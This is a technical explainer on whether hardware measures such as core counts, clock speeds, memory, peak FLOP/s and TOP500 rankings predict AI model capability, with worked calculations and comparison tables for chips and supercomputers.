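# How well hardware scale measures predict AI capability

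## What is measured about hardware, and what counts as predicting capability

Hardware scale measures describe how large or fast a computer is. They include the number of processor cores, how fast the cores run, how much memory they can reach and how many arithmetic operations they perform each second. Forecasters, investors and governments use these figures to judge what artificial intelligence systems can do now and what later ones will do. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives some support for this practice. It describes scale as dominating the history of the field and reports that developers who trained systems with more computation, power and data consistently got better performance. But how much a hardware figure reveals about a given system's ability depends on the figure, the ability and the kind of prediction.

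The best-known ranking of computers, TOP500, can be a poor guide to AI capability. It appears every June and November and orders supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a standard test of solving linear equations. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with 13.8 million cores, is first in the November list from TOP500 (2026), but it has not produced a leading AI model. The AI work that Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* describes is a specialised model for compressing Earth-observation data, with 6.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest site in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has the equivalent of about a million. Neither appears in the top ten that ITPro's *The AI data center boom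 is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reproduces from the same November list.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of this to two features of the ranking. Entry is voluntary, and running Linpack takes expensive machines and engineers away from work that earns money. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which modern AI software hardly needs. A high rank is good evidence of speed at one kind of scientific calculation.

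### The terms on a specification sheet

A core is a unit of a processor that executes instructions. Clock speed is the number of cycles that a processor runs per second, in gigahertz (billions). Neither figure gives a computing speed alone, because designs differ in how much arithmetic a core finishes in one cycle. LineShine's processor, the LX2, has 304 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, and the supercomputing specialist Lockwood gives 128 operations per core per cycle for 64-bit numbers. Multiplying the three gives the chip's peak speed, the rate it would reach if every core were busy in every cycle:

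304 × 1.55 billion × 128 ≈ 60.3 trillion operations per second

Core counts are also hard to compare across designs, because a comparison is meaningful only if every count uses the same definition of a core. The Next Platform (2025) totaled the cores of the machines new to the November 2025 list by adding the cores of ordinary processors to the "streaming multiprocessors" of graphics chips, which are blocks that each contain many smaller arithmetic units. Chip makers often count those smaller units as cores instead.

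The operations in these figures are floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. FLOP is a count of these operations, used for the total computation in training a model, and FLOP/s is a rate, used for a machine's speed. (Under the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a multiplication and an addition done in one step count as two operations.) Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The first Colossus, xAI's older machine, had a peak of 2×10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. At that rate the training would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and longer in practice, since no machine runs at its peak for a month.

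Any figure in FLOP/s needs to state the number format, which is how many bits the computer uses to store each number (64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4). Using fewer bits reduces precision but lets the same chip do more operations per second. The LX2's peak rises from 60 trillion operations per second at 64 bits to 240 trillion at 16. Chips with circuits built for low precision gain far more, so the choice of format can change how machines compare. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which contains H100 accelerators, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no such chips. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast on the 64-bit Linpack test, but its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly seven times as high as Fugaku's.

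Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can read that data. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory, which is roughly a fourteenth as fast according to measurements Lockwood collects. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes and fits in the fast memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for the fast memory. The chip's peak FLOP/s figure is the same for both models, but for the larger one the chip must either fetch data from the slower memory or share the model with other chips.

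Most AI work runs on accelerators. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes these as chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that are particularly efficient at doing many calculations in parallel, as most of the arithmetic in AI can be done. Because data centres mix accelerators of several makes and generations, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The unit lets analysts compare a site full of Google's chips with one full of Nvidia's, but like all peak figures it doesn't measure the performance chips achieve in use, and it leaves out memory and the network between chips.

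Accelerators are used mainly for training, which sets a model's parameters, and inference, which runs the trained model to get answers. Training usually happens once, at great expense, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. The same data centre can do both, along with research experiments, so its size sets an upper limit on the computing power its owner could use for training there but is a poor estimate of how much the owner actually used.

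### From the chip to the capability

A forecaster who predicts an AI system's ability from hardware has to work through several steps, each of which adds error. The specification sheet gives the hardware's peak speed, and software attains some part of it. Attained speed multiplied by time gives training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. Training compute helps determine the model's test scores, which are evidence about what it can do in the world. A forecaster who is too high by a factor of two at each of three steps ends up too high by a factor of eight.

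LineShine shows how the second step depends on the task. It attained 2.198 quintillion (10^18) FLOP/s on Linpack, a 64-bit test, which is about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It attained 1.54 quintillion when training the Earth-observation model, even though the training used 16-bit numbers, for which each chip's peak is four times as high. The training run may have occupied only part of the machine, so the two rates are not directly comparable. They still show why utilisation, the share of peak that a workload attains, needs to be measured for each AI workload.

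The length of a training run can matter as much as the speed of the hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Developers made up part of the difference by training for longer. An estimate based only on supercomputer performance would have understated the growth in training compute, by a margin that compounded every year.

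Hardware also affects a model's ability after training. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22 percent of the problems in a mock mathematics competition when it answered directly, and 58 percent when it could first generate a long stretch of reasoning. Both scores came from the same model, so training compute alone cannot explain the difference. The supply of inference and the supply of chips also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

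### What stands in for capability

Researchers measure capability indirectly, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only if its problems are neither too easy nor too hard for them. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92 percent on a set of school arithmetic problems and 1 percent on the mock competition. A better model could therefore score at most 8 points higher on the arithmetic problems, and a worse one at most 1 point lower on the competition. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years.

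The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Developers can also inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks.

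METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship holds, steady growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of unit. Both measures cover only part of capability, because they rest on tasks that can be written down and scored, and much useful work is hard to put in that form.

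### Three kinds of prediction

People who say that hardware predicts capability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can give no support to another.

Some people say a hardware measure predicts capability if, of two existing machines or models, the one with the larger figure does better. This requires only that the order be right, whatever the cause. For example, a company with the most computation may also hire the strongest researchers and buy the best data. Training compute would then rank its models correctly but cause only part of their lead.

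Others mean the causal effect of adding computation, or how far a score would rise if the same developer used the same method with ten times as much computation. Estimating this requires models that differ in little else. Meta's Llama 2 family comes fairly close. In Epoch AI's data, its versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters score 98, 105 and 117 on the ECI, a gain of about 18 points for a tenfold increase in size.

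Forecasting what AI systems will do in 2030 requires predicting the hardware, the effect of that hardware on capability, and the changes in method made in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues project only the hardware, so their projection could be exactly right without establishing what the models will be able to do. If past trends continue, they expect the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 to have two million chips, perform 2×10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits and need 9 gigawatts of power, which they doubt any single site could easily supply.

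### Why a strong correlation can mislead

Claims about hardware and capability often rest on a correlation across many models, and the size of that correlation depends heavily on how widely the models differ. In an invented example, a large set of models has training compute spread evenly by powers of ten from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the expected score. Differences in data and method scatter the actual scores around the expected score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of the models score within 5 points of what their compute predicts.

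The correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is then about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. Compute looks like an excellent predictor, and over the whole range it is one. The picture changes when someone has to say which of two particular models will score higher:

| Difference in training compute | Expected difference in score | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
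|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | no basis for choosing |
| 2-fold | 3 points | 66% |
| 10-fold | 10 points | 92% |
| 100-fold | 20 points | 99.8% |

When two models differ twofold in compute, the forecaster is wrong one time in three. If the set contains only models within a threefold range of compute, the correlation drops to about 0.27, even though the same rule generated the scores. The correlation is high over the wide range because the models at the bottom and top lie 50 points apart, which is much larger than the 5-point scatter.

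Many of the comparisons people care about, such as a buyer choosing between two leading models or a government asking whether one national laboratory is ahead of another, fall in the narrow range, where rivals' budgets are usually within a few multiples of each other. Scores can also vary widely among models of the same size. Among 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Epoch AI's scores run from 92 for Baichuan-7B, released in June, to 112 for Mistral 7B, released in September. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2. Training compute may explain some of Mistral's lead, because it depends on how much text each developer used as well as on model size.

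## Core counts, clock speeds and memory in consumer machines, clusters and supercomputers

Computers with similar specifications can differ in speed as much as AI models of the same size differ in score. Japan's Fugaku has 7.6 million cores and Germany's JUPITER has 4.8 million, according to the same ranking, yet JUPITER is more than twice as fast on the Linpack benchmark. Among single chips, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has more cores and a higher clock speed than the company's H100, but its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which AI software uses heavily, is about a fifth of the H100's.

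The table compares three chips, one server and six large machines. TF, PF and EF stand for 10^12, 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s. An ≈ marks a figure calculated by multiplying or dividing published figures, and a dash marks a figure missing from the sources named below.

| Machine | Cores, and whose definition | Clock (GHz) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak, 64 bits | Peak, 16 bits | Peak, 8 or 4 bits | Power |
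|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (consumer GPU) | 21,760 (Nvidia, "CUDA cores") | 2.41 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 1.64 TF | 209.5 TF | 419 TF (8), 1.68 PF (4) | 575 W |
| H100 (accelerator) | 16,896 (Nvidia, "CUDA cores") | 1.78 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 67 TF | ≈989 TF | ≈1.98 PF (8) | 700 W |
| MI355X (accelerator) | — | — | 288 GB | — | ≈79 TF | — | ≈5 PF (8), ≈10 PF (4) | — |
| Server with eight H100s | ≈135,000 (Nvidia, "CUDA cores") | 1.78 | ≈640 GB | ≈27 TB/s | 535 TF | ≈7.9 PF | ≈15.8 PF (8) | ≈5.6 kW, accelerators only |
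| Lux | — | — | 1.1 PB | — | 317 PF | — | 20 EF (8), 40 EF (4) | — |
| Eagle | 2,073,600 (TOP500) | 2.0, host | ≈1.2 PB, accelerators only | ≈48 PB/s | 847 PF | ≈14 EF | ≈28 EF (8) | — |
| JUPITER | 4,801,344 (TOP500) | 3.0, host | — | — | 1.23 EF | ≈23 EF | ≈47 EF (8) | 15.8 MW |
| El Capitan | 11,340,000 (TOP500) | 1.8, host | ≈5.8 PB | — | 2.82 EF | — | — | 29.7 MW |
| LineShine | 13,789,440 (TOP500) | 1.55 | 13 PB, of which 1.5 PB fast | ≈181 PB/s | 2.74 EF | 11 EF | 40 EF (8, integers) | 42.2 MW |
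| Colossus 2 | — | — | — | — | — | ≈1,500 EF | — | — |

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* gives the figures for the consumer card, except its bandwidth and speeds, which come from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100's speeds, memory and power, and *H100 white paper* gives its core count and clock. The server's 64-bit speed comes from NVIDIA (2023), and its other entries are eight times those of one H100. The entries for Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Lux has a little over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators, so dividing its totals by 4,000 gives approximate speeds for one chip.

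The clock speeds, 64-bit peaks and power figures for the four machines with TOP500 core counts come from TOP500 (2026), which has no power figure for Eagle. "Host" marks the clock speed of the ordinary processors that direct the accelerators. The speed for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents multiplied by the H100's 16-bit speed.

Some of Nvidia's published speeds are twice those in the table. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 TF at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The starred figures apply only when the software has set half the numbers in a matrix to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Most developers don't train models that way, so the table uses the figure for ordinary, or "dense", arithmetic.

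### Peak speed from cores, clock and operations per cycle

The multiplication that gives the peak speed of one of LineShine's LX2 chips also works for a whole machine:

peak = cores × clock speed × operations per core per cycle

LineShine has 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), each with two 304-core processors, which gives 13,789,440 cores. At 1.55 gigahertz and 128 operations per cycle:

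13,789,440 × 1.55 billion × 128 ≈ 2,735.82 PF

This is the theoretical peak that TOP500 lists. Specification sheets often omit the third number, operations per cycle.

Comparing LineShine with Sunway TaihuLight, China's previous leader on the list, shows how much operations per cycle matter. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives TaihuLight 10.6 million cores at 1.45 gigahertz and a peak of 125.4 PF. LineShine has 1.3 times as many cores and a clock 1.07 times as fast. A forecaster using only those two figures would expect a machine about 1.4 times as fast, but LineShine's peak is 22 times as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from operations per cycle, which rose from about 8 per core to 128. Fugaku performs 32.

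Most of LineShine's 128 operations come from a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) describes the unit in each LX2 core, which takes two 64-byte rows of eight 64-bit numbers. It multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other and adds the 64 products to 64 running totals. Each step is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations, so a core that completes one step per cycle reaches the listed peak.

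A vector unit, an older kind of circuit, would pair off the same sixteen numbers and do eight multiplications and eight additions. The matrix unit does eight times as much arithmetic on the same data, which matters because fetching data takes a large part of the time and energy used in computing. A core can run more than one vector instruction at once, which narrows the gap. The wave-propagation paper puts the matrix unit's peak speed at about four times that of the core's vector instructions. Software that can't be written as matrix multiplication is therefore limited to about a quarter of the listed speed. AI models suit matrix units well because they mostly multiply matrices.

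The LX2's fourfold gain at 16 bits also comes from operations per cycle, which rise from 128 to 512 per core while the core count and clock speed stay the same.

### Three ways to count the cores in one machine

Eagle, which ranks seventh on the TOP500 list, contains about 14,400 H100s. The list records 2,073,600 cores for the whole machine, but by Nvidia's way of counting, the H100s alone have about 243 million.

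All three numbers describe the same hardware. Eagle has 14,400 H100s, each with 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that TOP500 counts as cores. That makes 1,900,800 cores, and the machine's CPUs add 172,800, for a total of 2,073,600. Nvidia counts the small arithmetic units inside the multiprocessors, 128 in each, and calls them CUDA cores. That makes 16,896 per chip and 243.3 million in all. Each H100 also has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, so Eagle has about 7.6 million of those.

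Hardware specialists mostly agree with the ranking. HWCooling's *Blackwell*, an analysis of Nvidia's consumer chips, calls the term "core" inaccurate for the small units Nvidia markets as CUDA cores. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes the streaming multiprocessor as the part of a GPU closest to a core in an ordinary processor. By that definition, the RTX 5090 has 170 cores, each containing 128 CUDA cores, for a total of 21,760 CUDA cores.

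The same method explains the other totals in the top ten. JUPITER uses Nvidia chips that combine a 72-core processor with a GPU of 132 multiprocessors, which TOP500 counts as 204 cores. Dividing JUPITER's total of 4,801,344 cores by 204 gives exactly 23,536 chips. In El Capitan, the American machine that ranks second, each node has 96 ordinary cores and four GPUs with 228 compute units (AMD's counterpart of streaming multiprocessors) apiece. That makes 1,008 cores per node, so El Capitan's official total of 11,340,000 corresponds to 11,250 nodes. Dongarra counts the same way but starts from 11,424 nodes and gets about 11.5 million cores.

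Even under one definition, cores can differ greatly in how much computing they do. An LX2 core and an RTX 5090 multiprocessor each complete about 512 operations per cycle at 16 bits, while an H100 multiprocessor completes roughly 4,000. A million H100 multiprocessors would therefore do about as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle as eight million LX2 cores.

### A gaming card and an H100

The RTX 5090 has 29 percent more CUDA cores than the H100, and its listed clock speed is 35 percent higher. If each core did the same work per cycle, the RTX 5090 would be about 1.7 times as fast. It is faster at 32 bits, where both chips use their ordinary arithmetic units, with 105 TF against the H100's 67. At 16 bits, however, the H100 reaches 989 TF, which is 4.7 times the RTX 5090's 209.5.

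The reversal comes from the much larger matrix units in the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip. These units do nearly all of the chip's work in AI. Dividing each chip's 16-bit speed by its number of CUDA cores and its clock speed gives about 30 operations per core per cycle for the H100 and 4 for the RTX 5090.

Some sources list the RTX 5090 at 419 TF at 16 bits, twice the figure in the table. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*, the chip can add the products of 16-bit numbers to a running total held in either 16 or 32 bits. The table's figure is for the 32-bit total, which is more accurate because small additions to a large sum are easily lost to rounding, but which halves the speed on this card. Even at 419 TF, the card would have less than half the H100's speed.

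Nvidia's advertised speeds make the RTX 5090, a gaming card, look closer to the H100 than it is. The card is advertised at 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is 85 percent of the highest figure on the H100's data sheet, 3,958. But the card's figure is for 4-bit numbers and the H100's is for 8-bit numbers, and both assume that half the numbers are zero. Without that assumption, and using 8-bit numbers with 32-bit totals, the card reaches 419 TF, about 21 percent of the H100's speed.

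A chip family's name is no better a guide. Nvidia uses the name Blackwell for the design of both the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and its newer data-centre chips. In a presentation, NVIDIA (2025) listed the data-centre version at 15 petaflops in dense 4-bit arithmetic, about nine times the RTX 5090's 1.68 petaflops.

The LX2, the processor in the top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, is similar to the RTX 5090 gaming card in 16-bit speed, memory and power. It reaches 241 TF at 16 bits, 15 percent more than the card. Both have 32 GB of fast memory, and Dongarra gives the LX2's power as 690 watts, against 575 for the card. At 64 bits, however, the LX2 is about 37 times as fast, and LineShine leads the world ranking because the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, LineShine's peak speed equals that of about 52,000 RTX 5090s.

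### Memory

Consumer and data-centre chips differ as much in memory as in speed. A 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 140 GB needs at least five RTX 5090s, two H100s or one MI355X, not counting working memory. The RTX 5090 also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, so five of them are harder to run as one machine than two H100s.

For large machines, total memory can mislead because it combines fast and slow memory. LineShine has about 13 PB in total, more than ten times the 1.2 PB in Eagle's accelerators, but only about 1.5 PB of that is high-bandwidth memory comparable to Eagle's. The two machines therefore have similar amounts of fast memory, although LineShine's peak 64-bit performance is more than three times as high.

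Published specifications also contain errors. Dongarra's report gives each LX2 processor 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory in two places and 64 GB in a third. The 64 GB is almost certainly the total for a node with two processors, since *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on LineShine, gives 32 GB per processor and 64 GB per node. The wave-propagation paper gives the same figure for high-bandwidth memory, but it lists the clock speed as 1.6 GHz and the slower memory as 1 TB for each half of the processor, eight times Dongarra's figure. Using the wrong number would introduce an error of a factor of two for high-bandwidth memory and eight for slower memory, before any assumption about AI.

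### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speed was once a reasonable guide to a computer's speed because it rose with each generation of chips. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz desktop processor by the end of 2004, but none of the ten fastest supercomputers of November 2026 has a listed clock speed above 3.1 gigahertz.

Heat stopped the rise. The power that a chip uses in switching its transistors is roughly

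power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance reflects how much charge each switch has to move. For decades, smaller transistors had lower capacitance and ran at lower voltages. Makers could therefore raise the clock and fit more transistors into the same area without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltages had fallen so far that transistors leaked a significant current even when switched off. Lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse, and raising the clock at a constant voltage made the chip hotter.

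A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises steeply with speed. If voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, and running a core 20 percent faster takes 73 percent more power. Two cores at 80 percent of the original clock take about the same power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02). They do 1.6 times as much work if the software can divide the job between them.

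Chipmakers therefore used their additional transistors for more cores, and later for wider vector and matrix units. This suits AI, since a large matrix multiplication divides easily into parts. The shift also means that a slow clock often indicates a highly parallel machine. LineShine, for example, has the lowest clock in the top ten.

A listed clock speed is also only nominal. Nvidia gives the RTX 5090 a "boost" clock of 2.41 gigahertz, but Chips and Cheese cites tests in which the card reached 2.91. TOP500 warns that it calculates theoretical peaks from the advertised clock, which some processors exceed. The H100's published speed has changed for a similar reason. Nvidia's product page gives the chip 60 teraflops at 64 bits and its data sheet gives 67, about 12 percent more, as one would expect if the clock behind the figure had risen from 1.78 to 1.98 gigahertz.

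### Cores and clocks tested against Linpack speed

The ten fastest machines on the November 2026 list allow a simple test of whether core counts or clock speeds put computers in the right order. TOP500 reports that these ten have not changed since June. A suitable measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n machines, with d the difference between a machine's places in the two rankings:

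rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

| Machine | Linpack speed (PF) | Cores (millions) | Place by cores | Listed clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 13.79 | 1 | 1.55 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 11.34 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 9.07 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 9.26 | 3 | 2.4 |
| JUPITER | 1,000 | 4.80 | 6 | 3.0 |
| HPC7 | 572 | 3.46 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 561 | 2.07 | 10 | 2.0 |
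| HPC6 | 478 | 3.14 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 7.63 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Alps | 435 | 2.12 | 9 | 3.1 |

For core counts, the squared rank differences add up to 30, which gives a correlation of 0.82. Fugaku and Eagle account for 25 of the 30. Fugaku has many simple cores, while most of Eagle's are H100 multiprocessors, and Eagle's Linpack speed per core is 4.7 times Fugaku's. Multiplying Fugaku's core count by Eagle's speed per core would therefore overestimate Fugaku's speed by a factor of 4.7. Core counts can put machines in roughly the right order and still give a poor estimate of an individual machine's speed.

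The correlation between listed clock speed and machine speed is about −0.57, or −0.60 with the usual correction for machines that share a clock speed, so the faster machines tend to have slower clocks. This is weak evidence, because with only ten machines a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The listed clock speed also applies to only a small part of most of these machines. In Eagle, the listed 2 gigahertz is the speed of the ordinary processors, which hold 8 percent of the cores and do little of the arithmetic. Only LineShine and Fugaku do all their computing on the cores whose clock speed is listed.

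Theoretical peak predicts the order much better than core count does, with a correlation of 0.98. It includes operations per cycle, which core counts leave out, and uses the same 64-bit format as the test. The machines still attain different shares of their peak, from 51 percent for Aurora to 82 percent for Fugaku. Power consumption predicts the order less accurately than core count, with a correlation of 0.67 among the nine machines with reported figures. Fugaku is again the main exception, because it uses as much power as El Capitan but runs at a quarter of the speed.

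### How the order changes with the test

TOP500 bases its main ranking on High Performance Linpack (HPL) but also publishes results for two other tests. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) also solves equations, but of a kind common in simulations, where most entries in the matrix are zero and the computer does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. HPL-MxP, the closest of the three to AI work, solves the same kind of problem as HPL, but the machine can do most of the work in a low-precision format and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

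| Machine | HPL, and rank | HPCG, and rank | HPL-MxP, and rank | Speed-up, HPL-MxP over HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 PF (1) | 22.0 PF (1) | 7.92 EF (4) | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 PF (2) | 17.4 PF (2) | 16.7 EF (1) | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1,353 PF (3) | 14.1 PF (4) | 11.4 EF (3) | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1,012 PF (4) | 5.6 PF (6) | 11.6 EF (2) | 11.5 |
| Fugaku | 442 PF (9) | 16.0 PF (3) | — | — |
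| CHIE-4 | 135 PF (21) | 3.8 PF (8) | 3.3 EF (5, in November 2025) | 24.4 |

The HPCG column is from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The mixed-precision results are from TOP500's June announcement, except for the speed and rank of CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank. Those two figures are from TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system*.

Every machine runs far below its peak on HPCG, mostly because of limited memory bandwidth. LineShine attains 0.8 percent of its peak and El Capitan 0.6 percent. An LX2 processor can read about 4 TB/s, or 500 billion 64-bit numbers a second. If it does one multiplication and one addition with each number, it performs 1 trillion operations a second, which is 1.7 percent of its 60.3 TF peak. More arithmetic units would not help, since the existing ones are already idle nearly all the time for lack of data. Fugaku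 attains about 3 percent of its peak, probably because all of its memory is high-bandwidth. It is a quarter as fast as El Capitan on HPL but 92 percent as fast on HPCG.

Some real applications, like the HPCG benchmark, reach only a small fraction of a machine's peak speed. According to Dongarra, the brain simulation on LineShine reached 24.4 PF on 18,432 nodes. That is roughly 1 percent of those nodes' combined 64-bit peak of about 2,220 PF.

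LineShine drops to fourth on HPL-MxP, where El Capitan is more than twice as fast despite being 18 percent slower on HPL. LineShine is 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. Its processors are only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so better software could add little. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora have accelerators that gain more speed at low precision. CHIE-4, which has less than a twentieth of LineShine's cores, uses Nvidia's B200 accelerators, built mainly for AI, and is 24 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP.

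The effect is even larger for Lux, which ranks 14th with a 64-bit peak of 317 PF. Tom's Hardware gives its peak as 20 EF for training in 8-bit arithmetic and 40 EF for inference in 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit one. LineShine's peak is 8.6 times that of Lux at 64 bits and about twice as high at 8 bits, although LineShine's 8-bit figure is for whole numbers, which are less convenient for training. The LX2 does not support 4-bit arithmetic. Using that format, Lux's 4,000 or so accelerators match the highest peak that LineShine's 45,360 processors reach in any format.

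For the same reason, H100-equivalents depend on the number format. An MI355X equals about 1.2 H100s at 64 bits and 2.5 at 8 bits. LineShine equals about 41,000 H100s at 64 bits but only about 11,000 at 16 bits. Eagle is six places below LineShine in the main ranking but has a higher 16-bit peak, because it has 14,400 actual H100s.

### The machines outside the list

Only 27 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list were new, the lowest number since the ranking began in 1993. The combined Linpack speed of all 500 rose 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). ITPro attributes the slowdown to companies building AI data centres, which have bought so much memory and so many other components that other buyers struggle to get them.

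AI data centres are absent from the ranking for reasons other than speed. A machine needed 2.857 PF on Linpack to enter in November. Eagle attains about 39 TF for each of its H100s. At that rate, 74 H100s would be enough, and they would fit in ten servers of the kind in the table. Any sizeable AI company could enter several machines.

The AI data centres missing from the TOP500 list have much more capacity than the machines on it. At Eagle's Linpack speed per chip, all 500 machines together equal about 500,000 H100s. ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate from the same month that puts the largest known AI data centres at 15.8 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times as many. This comparison is rough. Newer AI chips have improved less on the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack uses than on the formats AI uses, so the data centres would have a smaller lead on Linpack. Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure,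 more than 15 million, for the whole world's AI capacity, so it is unclear how much lies outside the known sites.

Estimates of individual sites also vary. ITPro gives Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene a combined 2,120,369 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's data-centre listing puts the two nearer 2.5 million. The gap hardly affects a comparison with the ranked machines, because LineShine's 16-bit peak is less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's on Epoch AI's estimate.

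## From peak speed to the computation in a training run

In training, a chip's arithmetic units often wait for data, which keeps the chip below its peak speed. AI developers reach between 11 and 56 percent of peak, according to recent reports. Two developers could therefore train on identical machines for the same length of time, and one could do five times as much computation as the other. Much of the loss comes from moving data between a chip and its memory and between chips. Failures and idle time add to it.

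### The roofline rule

Engineers use the roofline rule to work out the highest speed a program can reach on one chip. As *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) notes, the limit depends on arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

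An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, or about 295 operations for each byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte will leave some of the arithmetic units idle, however well it is written.

Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes only a sixth of an operation per byte moved, because the chip reads two numbers and writes one for each addition, six bytes in all. Multiplying two large square matrices takes many more operations per byte, because the chip uses each number many times. If each matrix has n rows, multiplying them takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes (three matrices of n² numbers, at two bytes each). That is at most about n/3 operations per byte, so larger matrices can come closer to the chip's peak speed.

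| Job | Operations per byte | Limit on an H100 | Limit on an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists | 0.17 | 0.56 TF (0.06% of peak) | 0.30 TF (0.14%) |
| Multiplying matrices with 256 rows | 85 | 286 TF (29%) | 153 TF (73%) |
| Multiplying matrices with 1,024 rows | 341 | 989 TF (100%) | 209.5 TF (100%) |

The H100's peak is 4.7 times that of the gaming card, but on the 256-row matrices its limit is less than twice as high.

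Training a language model mostly involves large matrices, because developers process text in big batches. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it on thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), while a model answering a single user does far less arithmetic per byte fetched. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) accordingly treats arithmetic as the usual limit in large-scale training. It also warns that where memory is the limit, a GPU can look busy to monitoring software while its useful output falls.

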